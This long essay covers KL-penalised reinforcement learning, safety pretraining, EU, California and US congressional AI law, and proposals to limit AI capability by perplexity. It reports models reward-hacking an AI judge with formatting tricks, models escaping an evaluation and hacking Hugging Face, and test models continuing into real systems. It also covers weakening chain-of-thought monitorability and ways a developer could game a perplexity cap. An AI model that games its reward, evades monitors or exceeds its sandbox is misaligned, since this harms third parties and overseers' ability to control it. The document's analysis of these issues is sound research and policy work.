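Without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, models collapsed into confusing the AI judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. The penalty prevented this. When the judge was a program, the models had much less to exploit. The penalty then held the smaller model back and made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

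Gradient regularisation did best in both cases. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the model would change its score a lot, because the reward is more likely to be wrong there. Targeting this cause of failure therefore worked better than penalising distance from the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if a faulty reward had a broad, flat peak. Their models were also far smaller than frontier AI.

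Several developers have already dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model on tasks with a reliable checker. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it, and Kimi among those trained with it for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a wrong reward can pull a model but does not correct the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) argues that staying close to the reference model helps only if that model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

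A model that stays close to its reference model also keeps more of its existing skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some versions with reinforcement learning and others to imitate supplied answers. For a similar gain on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their other abilities. KL divergence from the original model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment and 71 per cent in language models.

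The reinforcement learning in those experiments had no KL penalty. The models stayed close because they were learning from their own answers, which mostly reinforces what they already do. This also makes it hard for them to discover rare solutions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but forgetting was less strongly correlated with KL divergence (0.52). Shenfeld and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning and coding, so their results do not show that a model would keep refusing harmful requests.

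### When the reference is a poor guide to safety

A penalty can keep a model close to its reference without keeping it safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that a reference model is usually an imperfect imitator of people. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the imitator has not seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A new model that does it one time in 1,000 has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

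The danger is greatest in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator has the least evidence of what people would do. A careful imitator must then assign some probability to many behaviours, especially simple ones, and reinforcement learning can amplify whichever earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator. Once a simple, unprecedented event occurs, a model can switch to pursuing nearly the maximum reward with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator. The size of that divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that could describe the event and the goal. More human data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but so slowly that the safe KL limit hardly rises.

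The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers set a hard limit on the teacher's total KL divergence over a conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching in 88.7 per cent of comparisons.

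With a limit of 10, the AI teacher was still silent much of the time. A model within that limit can always show a behaviour that the reference model shows in only one conversation out of 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,026 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the model was probably further from human behaviour than its KL divergence suggested. With the same total limit, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, although the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only that average could miss such a change.

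A silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous, and the proof concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple, unhuman behaviour even under a tight limit on how far a model may move from its reference model, but not the claim that advanced models will do so catastrophically. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the people it imitates assigns to it, and ask for help when the accounts disagree, though nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently. They also accept that any such limit could hold back a model more capable than people.

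### Building safety in earlier

A developer who distrusts the reference model can try to make a better one, which means changing pretraining unless they replace the whole design of AI systems. Suppose different pretraining had made the one-in-a-million answer a thousand times rarer. Later training on a faulty reward would then raise that answer's probability to about 33 per cent instead of 99.8 per cent with β at 0.05, and to 22 in a million instead of 2.2 per cent with β at 0.1.

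Developers do most safety training after pretraining, and it can be fragile. Even harmless further training can weaken it, according to *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which tested several changes to the pretraining data. To test whether safety lasted, the researchers trained each model further on school mathematics, then measured how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. With all the changes together, the rate fell to 20.0 per cent, the lowest in the study. Just removing unsafe text made the models less safe, but adding it back, rewritten to put it in a responsible context, made them considerably safer.

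*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) suggests that removing unsafe pretraining data may not be enough, because models in an artificial test environment that had seen only safe data could still combine what they had learned into unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data can give open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, safeguards that resist tampering. These findings may be compatible, since a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned but may need some knowledge of harm to recognise a harmful request.

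The text about AI in a model's training data also seems to affect its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The researchers recommend adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining alongside later safety training.

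The main drawback of changing pretraining is that it is hard to find out what works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that changes to pretraining data could be powerful, but that experiments with them can be expensive, error-prone and slow. Ackermann and colleagues could complete one of their small training runs in 84 minutes on eight processors, whereas testing a change in pretraining requires building a new model. An effect found at 6.9 billion parameters may also be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

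A developer can lower β, reset the reference or pretrain a new one, so the KL penalty does not by itself lock the developer into an inferior model. The expense of pretraining is a stronger reason to keep an old reference. After paying for a large model, a developer has good reason to correct its faults with further training, even if different pretraining data would have prevented them.

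## AI laws in Europe, California and Congress

Like a developer with an expensive model, legislators must choose between correcting what they have and starting again. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 and was revising it before its largest part applied. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill and signed a lighter one a year later. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, though its members had made three serious proposals. These cases offer some evidence on whether a weak law blocks a stronger one or helps it pass later.

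### The EU AI Act and its revision

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies must also label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds no new duties for most other uses.

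When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, these tiers depended on what a system was for. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit because the model behind it had no single purpose. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model poses if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The details are in the code of practice, which nearly 1,000 participants helped write, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

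The duties were to start in stages, but the European standards bodies fell behind. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies by following official standards, which were unlikely to be ready before late 2026, after the duties were due to begin. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed, as the law firm Garrigues noted.

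| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new bans | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

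*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended text, says that lawmakers did not roll back anything already in force. One of the new bans targets AI-generated sexual images of people made without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and companies more scope to process personal data when checking systems for bias. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's direct rules and into its own sector's law to avoid overlaps.

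The delay corrected a mistake in the timetable, which would have given companies duties without an agreed way to meet them. But the Commission could have written interim specifications instead, which the Act allowed if the standards were late. Postponement leaves job applicants, among others, without the high-risk protections for another 16 months. Many civil-society groups opposed reopening the Act at all and blamed American pressure for it, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. Parliament and the national governments restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. On the whole, the revision weakened protection temporarily and kept the Act's structure.

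In *A question of style*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) argue that the EU's attempt to anticipate every risk makes its rules hard to adapt, while American states can learn from one another. The Omnibus is partial evidence against their view, since it went from proposal to law in eight months, whereas the Act took more than three years. But lawmakers faced a deadline, and a postponement is easier to agree on than a new burden on industry. The rules for general-purpose models, which were written last, have stayed on schedule. They rely on a code that the Commission could get drafted quickly, while the older high-risk rules had to wait for formal standards.

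### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous. A group of experts he convened then recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower Senate Bill 53. Its main duties apply to developers that train models above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

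| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
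| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation for a first harmful violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million. The maximum under SB 53 is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

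Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and led to the removal of provisions on safety and liability. Last-minute amendments also narrowed the bill's whistleblower protection, leaving it to cover mainly employees whose job is to deal with safety risks. An engineer who discovered a danger while doing other work might not qualify.

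SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the incident, and Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's definitions, a developer must report a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the National Law Review. SB 1047 had a wider definition, which included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack, though its lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had risen.

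Very little of what developers report under California's SB 53 has reached the public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The office will publish anonymised totals of safety incidents from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The published safety plans have been more useful so far, because outsiders can compare them with what a company does. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish. The group believes this may have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

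### Three proposals in Congress

Lawmakers in Congress first tried to replace the state laws with a June 2026 draft that would have preempted (overridden) them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and followed in July. It required audits, risk assessments and incident reports, and set uniform national standards in place of the states' frontier laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

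By early December, the leading proposals had dropped preemption of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December; and the SAFE AI Act, which three House members released as a discussion draft on 2 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

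The three bills differ in what a company must do before it releases a model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models. The MONITOR Act would also use independent checkers, but a company would need the government's approval for each release, much as pacemakers need premarket approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

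The SAFE AI Act would go further than the other two by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capability. Companies have suggested such limits on a voluntary basis. The act is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

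The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders to halt a model available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. A shorter wait is also risky, as the EU found when its duties were about to take effect before its standards were ready. The early emergency power is a sensible compromise because it provides a backup while officials write the rules.

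### Whether a weak law blocks a stronger one

A weak law could prevent a better one by convincing voters that lawmakers have dealt with the problem, or by giving companies an arrangement they want to keep. But it could also give officials the experience and evidence they need to write a stronger one.

New York offers the clearest sign of a lighter law crowding out a stricter one. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After California adopted SB 53, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. California's lighter law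 had become the benchmark, and companies had an interest in following one set of rules. But without that benchmark, Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and left New York with no law.

Demands for stronger rules grew after SB 53 passed, and Illinois adopted its own frontier AI law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weak law leads companies to defend it, although a company that expects tougher rules may also ask for changes to shape them.

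The hack and other incidents that summer make it hard to isolate the effect of SB 53. Under punctuated equilibrium theory, such a crisis could have set off a burst of lawmaking even without SB 53. A weak law might well have relieved the pressure on legislators in a quieter year.

Preemption is a more direct obstacle because it takes away the states' power to do better. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could have forestalled stronger regulation. It would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a release, the department would have had to persuade a federal court,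 which would have weighed the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and users. Only Congress could then have tightened the rules. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and the automation of AI research. Anthropic said the draft's preemption language was imprecise and that the company would revise it.

Preemption raises *C*, the difficulty of changing over, in the inequality used earlier, because a state that wants a better law must first persuade Congress to allow it. This makes lock-in much more likely than a weak state law does, since California can still amend SB 53 and every other state can go further.

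The evidence that weak rules build towards stronger ones is also incomplete. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) compares two earlier sets of voluntary rules. In 2014, an American standards agency published a voluntary cybersecurity framework. Auditors of federal agencies adopted its categories in 2016, and in 2017 the president required agencies to use it. Agencies that adhered poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Several states then gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary blueprint from 2012, never became law. A draft bill to make it binding found no sponsors in 2015, after industry called it excessive and advocates complained of loopholes and preemption.

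Liu concludes that the cybersecurity framework became binding on federal agencies because the government controlled their budgets. The government had no such control over companies that collect personal data. The framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure. The government buys a great deal of AI, which gives it some leverage over developers, but a company can give up a federal contract more easily than an agency can give up its budget.

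Federal AI policy has partly followed the path of cybersecurity policy. An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and ruled out compulsory licensing. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, formalising what the administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act would likewise give binding powers to CAISI, which began as an institute for voluntary safety testing. In both cases, officials working under weak rules have built capacity that a stronger law could use. However, none of the three bills has passed, so nobody knows whether that capacity will help.

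California now has an office that receives incident reports, and developers routinely publish safety plans. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" meant to produce evidence for later laws. But the incident that did most to change legislators' minds fell outside the law's reporting rules, so that evidence came from elsewhere. SB 53 took effect only eleven months ago, the RAISE Act is due to start in January 2027, and the EU's high-risk rules are still a year away, so it is too early to tell whether these laws reduce harm.

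### Keeping a law open to change

Legislators can use three common devices to make a law easier to correct. One is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, had such a clause and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Sunsets favour whoever gains from inaction, which means the companies covered by a safety duty if that duty expires, and the states if preemption expires. Under the June draft, states would have recovered their powers after three years.

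Review clauses in AI laws require officials to reconsider the rules, but not to change them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and to report on the whole Act by August 2029. California's Department of Technology can advise the legislature to change which developers SB 53 covers, but legislators can ignore such advice and often will. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, treat revision as a crucial feature of good AI law but concede that governments tend to keep rules even when the evidence is against them.

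Delegation lets officials change part of a law without new legislation. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the bill's computing threshold starting in 2027, whereas SB 53 leaves that to the legislature.

The case for such devices is stronger if oversight weakens as AI becomes more capable. Liability depends on tracing harm to someone's decision, which is harder when a model acts on its own for days. Auditors have more behaviour to test in a more capable system. Limits on computing power should hold up better because chips are physical and countable, but they weaken too. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ calculations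 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴, and a fixed threshold could no longer catch it.

Nobody has measured how quickly most forms of oversight weaken, and some may improve, because AI can help auditors as it already helps engineers find old bugs. But if the argument is even partly right, an unchanged law protects people less each year, including the years legislators spend waiting for a review in 2029. The quickest remedy is to let officials change thresholds themselves, though officials who can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and developers will press them to.

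## Raising limits on AI capability one step at a time

Frontier AI companies already work under adjustable limits, most of which they set themselves. They train a more capable model, test it, release it to a few users and then to many, and are supposed to go further only when their safeguards are good enough. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on such limits and raise them together. This would be a stay-close rule, with distance measured by capability. It would work only if measured capability tracks danger and small steps reveal problems in time.

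### From staged release to safety frameworks

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while watching for misuse. Its leaders later decided that the best way to make AI safe was to give many people access to it, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). When two senior safety researchers left in 2024, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" and that "empirical understanding" could guide the company (quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). Lindblom defended small steps in government for much the same reason.

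In 2023, AI companies began publishing safety frameworks that set conditions for each step up in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had one of these capabilities.

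The companies wrote these frameworks and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Informal promises are weaker. The forum discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made that a firm public commitment, and several of its launches in 2026 advanced the frontier.

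Competition is a plausible reason for these retreats, since a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. Frameworks that focus on public release also don't cover what happens before it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic's strongest released model scored 179.4 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An unreleased model that Anthropic was already using internally in November scored 186.3.

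### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and Brockman set out their plan on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the plan's two principles in full. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

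The limits would apply even to AI that means well. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a sensible place to start because most other safeguards rely on monitoring. GoSafe could try risky robot controllers only because it could detect when the robot was getting into trouble. Similarly, an overseer who cannot follow a model's actions cannot tell when to use a backup. Monitoring today mostly relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants better monitoring before companies cross the limits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide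 limits on AI models*.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post also gives no timetable, mentions no role for governments, and leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman and Brockman had already called for democratic limits in a statement with Ilya Sutskever, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, but the new post has no procedure for setting them either.

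Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that loosens only after a successful demonstration can still hold a company back. But someone other than the company has to judge the demonstration, and OpenAI has not named anyone to do so.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each word (strictly, each token), the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the actual words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

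perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a text has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

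Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its figures for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last model.

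No one could have predicted new mathematics from those percentages. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between log-perplexities of 0.70 and 0.68, but he cannot list them. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one. Fixed steps in log-perplexity therefore leave much less time for testing than they used to.

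Perplexity has three advantages as a measure of AI capability. It does not max out as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, it can warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before the riskier training begins. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Scores are hard to compare between companies, do not correspond to particular dangers, and miss progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

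### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses in reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He combined OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

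| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores also rose across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5, while their losses all stayed at about 0.279. Those losses were measured on different text, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

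Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning. A company could have stayed within a perplexity limit for most of that time while its models improved faster than before.

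Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer could change how the last part of pretraining runs, or train for something other than predicting the next word, and still get a strong model after reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite.

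Subtler tricks would be enough. If a model gave one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in two, its log-perplexity would rise by 0.13, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would catch crude cheating, but would find it hard to decide whether some changes, such as predicting several words at once, count as cheating.

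### Pushing development from one method to another

Kaplan's third objection is the most serious. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would have a reason to put smaller pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of failure when they trained a model too long on a faulty reward.

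Kaplan's direct evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same later stages of training. In an automated audit, the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. The misalignment score (lower is better) was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the one most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain its score. He calls the evidence preliminary.

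There is also evidence for the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that the AI models used as monitors also get better with pretraining. On present evidence, more pretraining may make a model harder to monitor, while more reinforcement learning may give it more bad habits that need monitoring.

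Whether a cap on pretraining would do harm depends on how much of the lost capability companies make up by other means. Suppose a model gets 70 points of capability from pretraining and 30 from reinforcement learning, and each point from reinforcement learning is twice as dangerous. The total danger is 70 + 2 × 30 = 130. A cap then cuts pretraining to 60 points. If the company accepts a weaker model, the danger falls to 120. If it makes up five of the lost points with reinforcement learning, the danger stays at 130, and if it makes up all ten, the danger rises to 140. If the two kinds of training were equally dangerous, the cap could never raise the danger in this calculation.

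In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve without better pretraining. Across 19 open-weight models, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because a cap would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and the developers of those 19 models had no cap.

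A cap can also hold back changes that later arrive all at once, as friction does in public budgets. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that their companies could not use. If log-perplexity would otherwise have fallen by 0.156 in a year, a company that broke the agreement after twelve months could go from 0.76 to about 0.60 in a single training run, well past the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because a delay is useful in itself and companies could improve the standard once they had one. They would prefer to combine it with limits on research into new methods.

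According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. A low capability score is harder to fake than a high loss, because faking one means the company must either sell a worse product or lie. But the score is available only after the company has built the model.

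The computing thresholds in recent AI laws have the same weakness as a perplexity cap. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on the day of Kaplan's reply that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer calculations to train than California's threshold of 10²⁶. Better methods had replaced computing power, just as reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. Overseers using any single measure need to keep checking that it still tracks capability.

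### Warning signs while the harm is small

The main argument for raising capability in steps is that problems show up while models are still too weak to do great damage, and people have time to adjust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and to avoid drastic measures against speculative dangers. Sam Altman expressed a similar hope, that "society and the model will evolve together", in an August 2026 interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

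Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about adoption, so rapid gains in capability since 2025 do not refute it. It applies least well to AI companies themselves. Anthropic can use a new model for AI research before anyone outside the company has heard of it, without waiting for slow-moving customers to adopt it. Amodei has suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for such research, and he announced in November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

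Several incidents in 2026 tested the argument. During security evaluations, AI models got into real computer systems that were not part of the exercise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued the task. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

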